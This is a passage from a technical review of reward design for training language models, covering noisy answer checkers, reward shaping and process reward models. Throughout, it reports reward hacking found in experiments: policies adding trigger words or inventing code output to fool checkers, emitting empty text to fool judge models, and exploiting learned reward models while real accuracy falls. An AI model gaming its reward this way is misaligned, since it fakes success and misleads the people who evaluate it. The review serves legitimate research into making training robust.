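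$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*.$$

Take a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a false-negative rate of 0.20. A policy that is right with probability $p$ then receives, on average,

$$0.05\,(1-p)+0.80\,p=0.05+0.75\,p.$$

A policy that is right 40 per cent of the time receives an average reward of 0.35, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time receives 0.50. The checker's errors shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.15, but the better policy still receives more. The order stays the same as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

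The same holds for single responses in GRPO. In a large group where half the responses are right, an exact checker gives each right response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With the noisy checker, the average advantages are about 0.76 and −0.76. The update has the same direction but is weaker and more variable.

The noise is more serious on hard prompts. If only one response in 100 is right, about 86 per cent of the responses that the noisy checker accepts are wrong. Training can still work, because each wrong response has only a 5 per cent chance of a reward, while a right one has an 80 per cent chance, but it needs many more samples. This may be why false positives do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code in which the two error rates added up to 0.7. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives,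 compared with 20.8 under an exact check.

### Errors that the policy can cause

The calculation changes if the error rate depends on something the policy can write. Suppose the checker accepts 90 per cent of wrong responses that open with a certain phrase, but only 5 per cent of other wrong responses. A policy that never uses the phrase and is right 60 per cent of the time still receives an average reward of 0.50, while one that always uses the phrase and is always wrong receives 0.90. Being right every time without the phrase yields only 0.80, so the policy with the highest reward never solves the problem.

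A test before training could easily miss this. If 1 per cent of the original policy's wrong responses open with the phrase, the overall false-positive rate is 5.85 per cent, barely above 5. Reinforcement learning then makes the phrase more common because it earns rewards.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding deliberate errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy switched to Chinese under a more extreme rule that rejected correct answers in English.

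False positives that the policy could trigger were much more harmful. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, by about step 50 nearly every wrong response earned a reward. Rewards within each group were then almost identical, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below the usual value.

In two other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, reaching a final accuracy of 64.3 per cent. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with the exact checker. The policy had learned to write code for the calculation and invent the output, because it could not run the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

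The error rate alone doesn't predict which of these outcomes will follow. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on one side of the right answer could cause collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which gives a strictly higher error rate, caused only a plateau.

Real model-based checkers have weaknesses of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that responses with no content, such as empty characters or garbled text, easily fooled every generative checker they tested. Checkers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much more robust. Generating a critique made verifiers more accurate at choosing among finished solutions, but in that setting no policy was being trained against them.

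Training a checker to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which raised its recall from 49 to 62 per cent on answers that the rules had rejected and slightly improved its precision. But the policy they trained with it learned to exploit it and peaked at 55.6 per cent, below the 57.3 per cent they reached with the original checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case with another judge model, in which 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

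### Correcting the reward and correcting the answers

If the error rates are known and constant, the trainer can correct for them. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces the checker's reward with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

With the rates used above, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of about 1.27 and a rejected one about −0.07. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, because rewards of 1.27 and −0.07 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the normalised advantages.

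Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1-1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for right responses and −0.75 for wrong ones, so training shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones. To estimate the rate during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small model-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward with real checkers.

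This method assumes that the checker's error rates are roughly constant across prompts, and wrong reference answers violate that assumption. Suppose half the prompts have a wrong reference. The checker then rejects about half of the right responses overall, but it rejects all of them on the prompts with a wrong reference and none on the others. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so where the reference is wrong it can only reward responses that match the wrong answer, and knowing that the average error rate is 0.5 doesn't fix this.

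Earlier work had reported that a policy trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5 per cent of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that dataset and found that at least 16.4 per cent of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had marked an equivalent form of the correct answer as wrong.

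They removed these answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME than with correct references. It was about the same as when they rewarded the policy only for putting its answer in a box. With wrong references for half the problems, none of five improved training algorithms recovered the lost accuracy. These included Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which failed even when given the true error rate.

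Naturally occurring mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Policies trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than policies trained on the originals.

Other studies report much greater tolerance of errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after training with the reward reversed for a random 40 per cent of questions, and 75.9 per cent after training without errors. Gupta and Joshi argue that this is compatible with Zhu and Kang's result because the errors were different. A random reversal rewards all wrong answers alike, while Zhu and Kang's references were mistakes that the model had made, so it could easily reproduce them. Zhu and Kang report that the policy's average reward during training was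 149 per cent higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones. The policy clearly did collect rewards for its own mistakes, although no single trick works on every prompt. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless class the wrong references as errors that a policy can't exploit.

Some of the apparent tolerance may also be specific to the models tested. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

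The remedy depends on what causes the errors. When references are wrong, the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work was checking and correcting them. For false positives that the policy can trigger, they describe experiments that replaced the faulty checker with an exact one on some training steps. Where training had plateaued, using the exact checker on every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

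## Process rewards derived from outcome rewards

Even an exact checker scores only the whole response, so training penalizes the correct steps in a failed solution along with the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues proposed using reward shaping to turn that score into rewards for individual steps. The policy may then learn to collect the extra rewards instead of solving the problem.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

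*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the risk with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal to speed up learning, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can keep collecting reward without ever reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

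In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which extra rewards avoid this. Let the *potential* $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move forward, a move back costs an extra 3, and going forward and back loses 2, just as it did without the extra rewards.

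The theorem has two parts. First, adding an extra reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states this guarantee for a potential that stays fixed over time. Second, an extra reward of any other form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in others.

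To prove the first half, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that passes through states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$. For a language model, $s_0$ is the prompt, so every response to that prompt loses the same amount and every policy's expected return falls equally. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even among those that are only nearly optimal. With $\gamma=1$, the usual choice for language models, the constant also cancels in the $Z(x)$ of the KL-penalised objective, so the best policy under that objective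 doesn't change either.

Text generation allows a simpler test, which is whether the extra step rewards add up to the same total for every finished response to a prompt. This is enough because each state contains everything written so far, so there is only one way to reach it. Any set of step rewards is therefore a difference of potentials, with the running total as $\Phi$, and only the end condition can fail. For example, if the extra rewards total 0.4 more for response B than for response A, and the outcome reward favors A by 0.2, the combined reward wrongly favors B.

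Sources differ on whether the potential can change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that it can, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The cancellation requires only that a state's potential has the same value when a response enters the state and when it leaves. A trainer can meet this condition by scoring each batch with a frozen copy of $\Phi$ and updating the copy only between batches.

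The theorem also limits what we can infer about a reward from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that adding a potential leaves the inferred policy unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the reward includes one.

### The success rate as the potential

The theorem permits any potential, even a useless one that slows learning down. Klassen notes that if $\Phi$ were the optimal value function, the shaped task would be easy to learn, which suggests using an estimate of value. With a right-or-wrong outcome reward, the value $V(s)$ is the policy's success rate from the partial response $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected final reward after adding step $a$ to $s$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi=V$, the shaped reward is

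$$r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=A(s,a),$$

which is the *advantage*, the amount by which a step raises or lowers the expected final reward. Adding a step to a text has only one possible result, so the equality is exact. Where the next state is partly random, it holds on average.

In another attempt at the baker's problem, a policy that solves it half the time first works out that 18 rolls remain, and 75 per cent of continuations from there succeed. It then writes "18 ÷ 3 = 5", and only 25 per cent of continuations succeed, because the policy now has to correct the mistake. The last step gives the wrong answer of 20 dollars, so the outcome reward is 0.

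| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rolls remain | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 18 ÷ 3 = 5 bags | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 5 × 4 = 20 dollars | 0.25 | 0 (ended) | −0.25 |

The shaped rewards add up to −0.50, which is the outcome reward minus the success rate at the start. Every wrong solution to this problem gets the same total, and every right one gets +0.50. The last step, which a labeller might have marked correct or incorrect, gets −0.25 because it removes the remaining chance of catching the mistake.

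If the policy inserts a sentence after the first step, such as "So we know that there are 18 rolls left," the success rate stays at 75 per cent. Rewarding the change in success rate gives that sentence 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, but adding up the success rates themselves as step scores gives it 0.75. The wrong solution's raw total is then 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.00 without padding and 3.25 with three such sentences. A right solution with success rates of 0.75, 0.95 and 1 totals 2.70, less than the padded wrong one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about bonuses repeated at every step, which can favour longer trajectories. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, though it can still change which trajectory is best.

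A search procedure can use raw success rates if it only ranks alternative next steps from the same state $s$, because subtracting $V(s)$ from each rate wouldn't change their order.

How much a shaped reward helps depends on how the algorithm uses it. An algorithm that credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward, as the process version of GRPO does before normalisation, gives the first step 0.25 − 0.50 − 0.25 = −0.50, which discourages a good step because of a later mistake. This averages out over many continuations, since three in four succeed with a total of +0.50 and one in four fails with −0.50, for an average of +0.25. Crediting the step with only its own shaped reward gives +0.25 immediately, without the noise from later steps. However, that reward is only as accurate as the two success rates it is calculated from, whereas errors in later rates cancel in the full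 sum.

GRPO's normalisation weakens the guarantee further. It subtracts the group's average step reward from every step, which changes a response's total by an amount that depends on its number of steps. If a group does worse than its predicted success rate, the average shaped reward is below zero, so subtracting it gives a positive score to a filler sentence that earned 0. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, applies a potential difference under GRPO's normalisation, so the paper presents the theorem as support for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole procedure.

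### Estimating success rates from sampled continuations

A trainer can estimate the success rate of a partial solution by letting the policy finish it several times and checking the answers. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) used this method to label steps without human annotators. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) describes two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise. A PRM then learns to predict the labels.

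Hard labels often mark weak steps as good. With eight continuations, a step with a true success rate of 25 per cent gets a hard label of 1 about 90 per cent of the time, so the faulty division in the example would usually count as a good step. Even a step with a success rate of 5 per cent gets a 1 about a third of the time. Soft labels don't have this bias, but they are noisy. With eight continuations before the first step in the example and eight after it, the estimated rise in success rate has a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the true rise of 0.25. A PRM trained on many similar steps can average out some of this noise.

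Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low on hard problems, where the policy may find no right answer even from a sound step. A soft label is the share of successes, which is an unbiased estimate of the policy's own success rate. Shaping needs that estimate, but it can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra samples. Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

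The chance of success can also be estimated with less computation. An ORM that scores every token already predicts it at each point, and AutoPSV uses such a model to label the steps. *TACO* asks the model for an answer before and after it uses a tool and takes the correctness of each answer as the potential. The tool call earns 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. A single answer is a crude estimate of a success rate, but it requires only one sample at each point.

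In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) has the policy play the same tasks many times in ALFWorld, a text game with goals such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Where several attempts take the same action in the same state, he averages their final rewards and trains a PRM on the averages. This works because attempts at a game with short commands often reach the same state, whereas two long written solutions rarely share more than their opening words.

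The sampled estimate may not be necessary when a program can check each step as well as the result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can verify. The paper describes an ideal potential that rises along error-free steps, collapses at the first error, and then stays level, so that steps after the error earn zero. Because the true value function is unknown, the paper uses this potential as a guide for designing step rewards and claims no guarantee from it.

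### When the success rates come from another policy

Because a success rate depends on the policy that finishes the solution, rewards computed from old estimates can have the wrong sign once training has changed the policy. Suppose the old policy solved a problem 50 per cent of the time overall, but only 30 per cent of the time after setting up an equation, because it often made algebra mistakes. After training removes those mistakes, the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time from the equation, but the old estimates still give that step a reward of −0.20.

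If the algorithm adds up the shaped rewards, this error cancels out. A right answer reached through the equation earns −0.20 at that step and 1 − 0.30 = +0.70 afterwards, for the same total of +0.50 as any other right answer. If the algorithm credits each step only with its own reward, the later +0.70 doesn't count toward the decision to set up the equation, and the policy learns to avoid what is now its best approach. The theorem's guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy applies only when the algorithm optimizes the total shaped reward.

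A trainer who drops the outcome reward and trains the policy to maximise the PRM's scores has no protection against the policy exploiting the PRM. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter policy this way, using a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, eventually dropping from 82 to 70 per cent, while the PRM's reward kept rising. He also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree when the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together.

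His remedy is to work in rounds, each time collecting new attempts from the current policy, training a new PRM on them, and penalising the policy for moving far from the one that made the attempts. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 over three rounds.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) adds a process reward to the outcome reward. It rewards each step by how much the step changes the success rate of a separate policy, called the prover. On a hard problem, the policy in training may fail from almost every point, so its own success rate hardly changes from one step to the next, but another policy may be able to use a good step. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one can recover from nearly any mistake, so both give almost every step a process reward of zero.

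The prover's success rate can serve as a potential for reward shaping even though the prover is not the policy being trained. The prover's advantages over the steps of a response sum to the outcome minus its success rate at the start, so adding them to the outcome reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They are less reliable for crediting a single step, because a step that helps the prover may not help the policy being trained.

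### Step rewards from the ratio of two language models

Yuan and colleagues avoid sampling continuations altogether. Their method builds on the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. A reward can therefore be expressed, up to that constant, as the ratio of the probabilities that two language models give to a response. They drop the constant and define the score of a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ as

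$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

They train this model as an ORM, for example with the usual cross-entropy loss on right and wrong responses. The difference from an ordinary ORM is that the score splits into parts. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and each token contributes

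$$r_\theta(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the reference model continues "18 ÷ 3 =" with 6 half the time and 5 half the time, while the trained model writes 6 90 per cent of the time and 5 10 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, the reward for 6 is 0.05 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.03, and the reward for 5 is about −0.08. A filler word to which both models assign the same probability gets zero reward.

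They call this an *implicit PRM*, and they justify it by showing what the running total $q_t$ of the token rewards represents:

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The proof is short. By definition, $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is the ratio for the first $t$ tokens multiplied by the ratio for the rest. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the ratio for the rest is

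$$\sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})}=1,$$

because the trained model's probabilities sum to one. Only the ratio for the first $t$ tokens remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

The running total is thus a kind of average of the scores that the reference model's continuations would receive, and computing it doesn't require sampling them. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is very large and the highest score of any continuation when $\beta$ is very small. If half the continuations scored 1 and half scored 0, the ordinary average would be 0.5, while the running total would be 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.97 at $\beta=0.05$.

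Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the average and the maximum may be more accurate than soft or hard labels. The formula alone doesn't support this, because the ordinary average is the true expected score and the running total can only equal or exceed it. Any gain in accuracy must come from avoiding the noise in sampled labels. The identity also holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned anything about correctness, so whether the token rewards mean anything depends on how well the outcome training worked.

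Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each. They used the PRMs to choose among solutions from three models that solved between 9.6 and 63.2 per cent of MATH problems on a single attempt. The implicit PRMs did better than the researchers' own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd and used a small fraction of the compute. Training them further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them, which suggests that those labels added little information beyond the outcomes.

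### PRIME: updating the step rewards during training

Updating an implicit PRM requires only the checker's verdict on each new response, so it is practical to keep the PRM up to date with the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do this in a method called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the fixed reference model all start as copies of the same SFT model. Since the PRM and the reference are identical at first, every token reward starts at zero.

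In each iteration, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, four in the main experiment, and the checker marks them right or wrong. The trainer uses these labels to update the PRM. For each token, it then sums the token rewards from that point onward and adds the outcome reward, measuring both against their averages over the other responses to the same prompt. The policy update uses PPO's clipping rule.

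Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code, and compared PRIME with RLOO on outcome rewards alone. The last column is the average accuracy across their benchmarks:

| Training | Steps | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

The fair comparison is at 240 steps, where PRIME led by 4.1 points. It also reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40 per cent of the steps. Cui and colleagues report that each step took 24 per cent longer, but the timings they list, 680.3 and 530.7 seconds, work out to 28 per cent. Even so, PRIME reached that reward in about half the total time. It kept a lead of 3.7 per cent when both runs continued to 800 steps, so the benefit wasn't only a faster start.

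PRMs updated on the policy's own responses became more accurate during training, while a fixed PRM, trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples, started out accurate but became less so as the policy changed. The best starting point for an updated PRM was the plain SFT model rather than this specially trained PRM. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the PRM and the policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between the PRM's training data and the policy's responses.

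PRIME doesn't satisfy the condition for potential-based shaping. Its token rewards are differences of the running total $q_t$, which ends at $r_\theta(y)$, the implicit PRM's score for the whole response, whereas the condition requires it to end at zero. The policy therefore maximises the outcome reward plus this learned score. A wrong response can't outrank a right one to the same prompt if their learned scores differ by less than 1, but PRIME doesn't enforce that limit.

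One of their comparisons shows what happens when the condition is met. With $r_o$ as the checker's reward, they tried two ways of crediting token $t$:

$$A_t=r_o(y)-q_{t-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t=r_o(y)+r_\theta(y)-q_{t-1}.$$

The first formula uses the implicit PRM as a value estimate. It equals the sum of shaped rewards from token $t$ onward with the final potential set to zero, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The second is PRIME's version without the comparison between responses, and it did much better. Cui and colleagues conclude that implicit PRMs work better as rewards than as value estimates. But the two formulas differ only by $r_\theta(y)$, a score for the finished response that is the same at every token. The gain here therefore comes from adding a learned outcome score, not from finer credit for individual tokens. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit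 from adding an ORM's score to the checker's verdict. Their ORM stayed fixed, while PRIME's reward model keeps learning. That may explain the difference, though neither experiment isolates that cause.

PRIME also requires an outcome that is either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this restriction by training the implicit PRM on pairs of trajectories, one better than the other. It also replaces the fixed reference with a recent copy of the policy, so each step's reward is relative to what the policy would have done shortly before.

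### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Updating the PRM reduces its errors but doesn't remove them, and summing step scores lets the errors accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a policy can exploit this by writing more of the steps that the PRM wrongly scores high. PURE (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step through the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps add nothing.

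If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum is 2.6, and three filler steps at 0.75 each would raise it to 4.85. Under PURE, the first three steps have a return of 0.2 and the last has a return of 0. Filler can't raise the 0.2, and neither can a mistakenly high score on another step.

A mistakenly low score does more damage under a minimum than in a sum. If the third step was sound but the PRM misjudged it because it had only seen an older policy fail from that point, the whole solution up to there gets a return of 0.2. The minimum also favours responses with little content, since a single harmless sentence contains no bad step. PURE therefore combines the step scores with the checker's outcome reward, which such a sentence wouldn't earn.

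## What process rewards add to outcome rewards

The earliest comparison of process and outcome rewards found that process rewards made a policy's reasoning sounder but led to few extra right answers.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports two error rates for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K with several kinds of feedback. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution has at least one step that human annotators judged wrong. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

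The version with the least human guidance started from a prompt with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions per problem, and learned from those with the right final answer. The researchers trained the version with the most guidance by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the dataset's human-written solutions. They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 solutions. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from whether final answers were correct. The process reward model (PRM) learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Every step from that mistake onward counted as incorrect.

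| Policy training | Selection | Trace error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Right final answers | ORM | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Human solutions, then RL with the ORM | ORM | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Human solutions, then RL with the PRM | PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

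The large differences in trace error come from imitating human solutions and from using any reward model. Replacing the ORM with the PRM makes almost no difference, and the annotators disagreed too often for such a small difference to be measured. The PRM's trace error of 3.5 per cent would be 0.5 per cent if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 6.5 per cent if one was enough.

The ORM did so well because it had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example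 when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Their results also include an exception to Gao and colleagues' finding that an ORM adds nothing to a checker's verdict in training. Starting from the five-example prompt, RL with the ORM had a trace error of 5.5 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for learning from right answers directly, and its final-answer error was lower too. But the ORM run was much more selective, keeping only the highest-scoring of 96 solutions, while the other run kept every solution with the right answer.

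Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that step labels worked clearly better on MATH. OpenAI trained its PRM on PRM800K, a set of roughly 800,000 human step labels in which the labelling of each solution stops at the first mistake. It trained the ORM on 100 solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the PRM had in total. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each test problem, the PRM was right 78.2 per cent of the time, the ORM 72.4 per cent and a majority vote 69.6 per cent. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased.

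The two training sets differed in their solutions as well as their labels, because the researchers had chosen many convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K. They therefore ran a smaller experiment with labels from the large PRM instead of from humans. They trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM's step labels, its whole-solution labels, or final-answer checks. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Those trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels also outperformed those trained on final-answer checks. The researchers attribute this second result to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which final-answer checks mark as correct.

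The PRM also did best on 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for the ORM and 61.3 for a majority vote. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than the majority vote.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes its difference from the DeepMind result to scale. Its curves suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. This explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI study only tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions and didn't train a policy against them.

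### From selection to training

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. Its January 2025 report lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since labels from models were unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. Third, a policy trained against a PRM will learn to exploit it, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek considered PRMs good for reranking responses and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

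These are a developer's conclusions, not the results of a controlled experiment, but the point about exploitation fits Choudhury's runs, in which the PRM's reward kept rising while the policy's success rate fell. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that a PRM is a learned judge, so using one brings back the weakness that developers had avoided by checking answers with a program.

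The same month, the Qwen team at Alibaba published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which questions both the labels used to train PRMs and the tests used to evaluate them. PRMs trained on success rates from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, generalised less well than PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model. The team therefore kept only the examples on which the sampled estimate and the judge model agreed.

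The team also argued that best-of-N is a biased test of a PRM. Suppose the candidates for the baker's problem include the solution whose two mistakes cancel out to give 24. A PRM that misses the error in "18 ÷ 3 = 5" and picks this solution gets full credit, and a PRM gets no credit for catching the error. Tuning a PRM for best-of-N may therefore make it more like an ORM. The team found signs of this in existing PRMs, which often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer.

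Other tests have found that PRMs are less reliable on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 benchmark study in which PRMs generalised poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared a PRM's scores with the correctness of the final answers. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but on harder sets the PRM gave many correct solutions low scores. This is a problem for training because a policy needs step rewards most on hard problems.

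### Whether outcome labels lack information

If step labels do help, the reason could be that outcome labels lack the necessary information or that current algorithms use it badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. With a reward for each step, about ten responses usually show both options at every step, which is enough to compare them. If there is only a final score, but it is the sum of the 20 step rewards, each response gives an equation in those rewards. A few dozen equations are usually enough to work out the better option at each step, even if the best sequence, which occurs about once in a million responses, isn't in the data.

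Their main theorem covers a much wider class of problems. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes the true one, and that the data cover the states and actions a good policy would visit. Under these conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. That factor can be large, but for 20 steps it is far below a million. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

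The coverage condition is hard to meet with language models. In the example, the state is only the step number, so all responses pass through the same 20 states. A language model's state is everything written so far, so covering the states at the end of a response means covering whole responses. The theorem may therefore require an enormous amount of data with either kind of feedback.

The theorem also compares two views of the same reward. Human labels for sound reasoning define a different reward, since the solution with two cancelling mistakes has a correct final answer but unsound reasoning. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that final-answer labels could replace human labels for reasoning.

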